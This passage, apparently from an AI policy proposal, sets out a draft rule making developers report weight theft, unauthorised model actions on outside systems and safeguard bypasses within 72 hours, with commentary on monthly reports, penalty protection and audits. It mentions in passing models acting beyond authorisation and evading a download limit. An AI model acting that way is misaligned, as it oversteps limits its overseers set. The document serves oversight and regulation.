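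**Incident reporting.** *The developer must tell the regulator within 72 hours of reasonably suspecting that someone has copied model weights without permission, that a model has acted on an outside computer system without authorisation, or that someone has found a reliable way around required safeguards. The duty applies whether or not anyone has been hurt. Harmless unauthorised actions may go into a monthly report. A developer that reports on time pays no penalty under this law for the incident itself unless it acted recklessly.*

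A plain prescriptive rule works best for incident reporting. Staff dealing with a theft at night should not have to debate whether it is serious enough to report. A monthly report for minor events, such as a model evading a download limit, keeps them from burying urgent ones. Protection from penalties gives developers less reason to avoid looking for incidents. To catch developers that fail to report incidents, auditors could compare a random sample of their records with the reports the regulator received.
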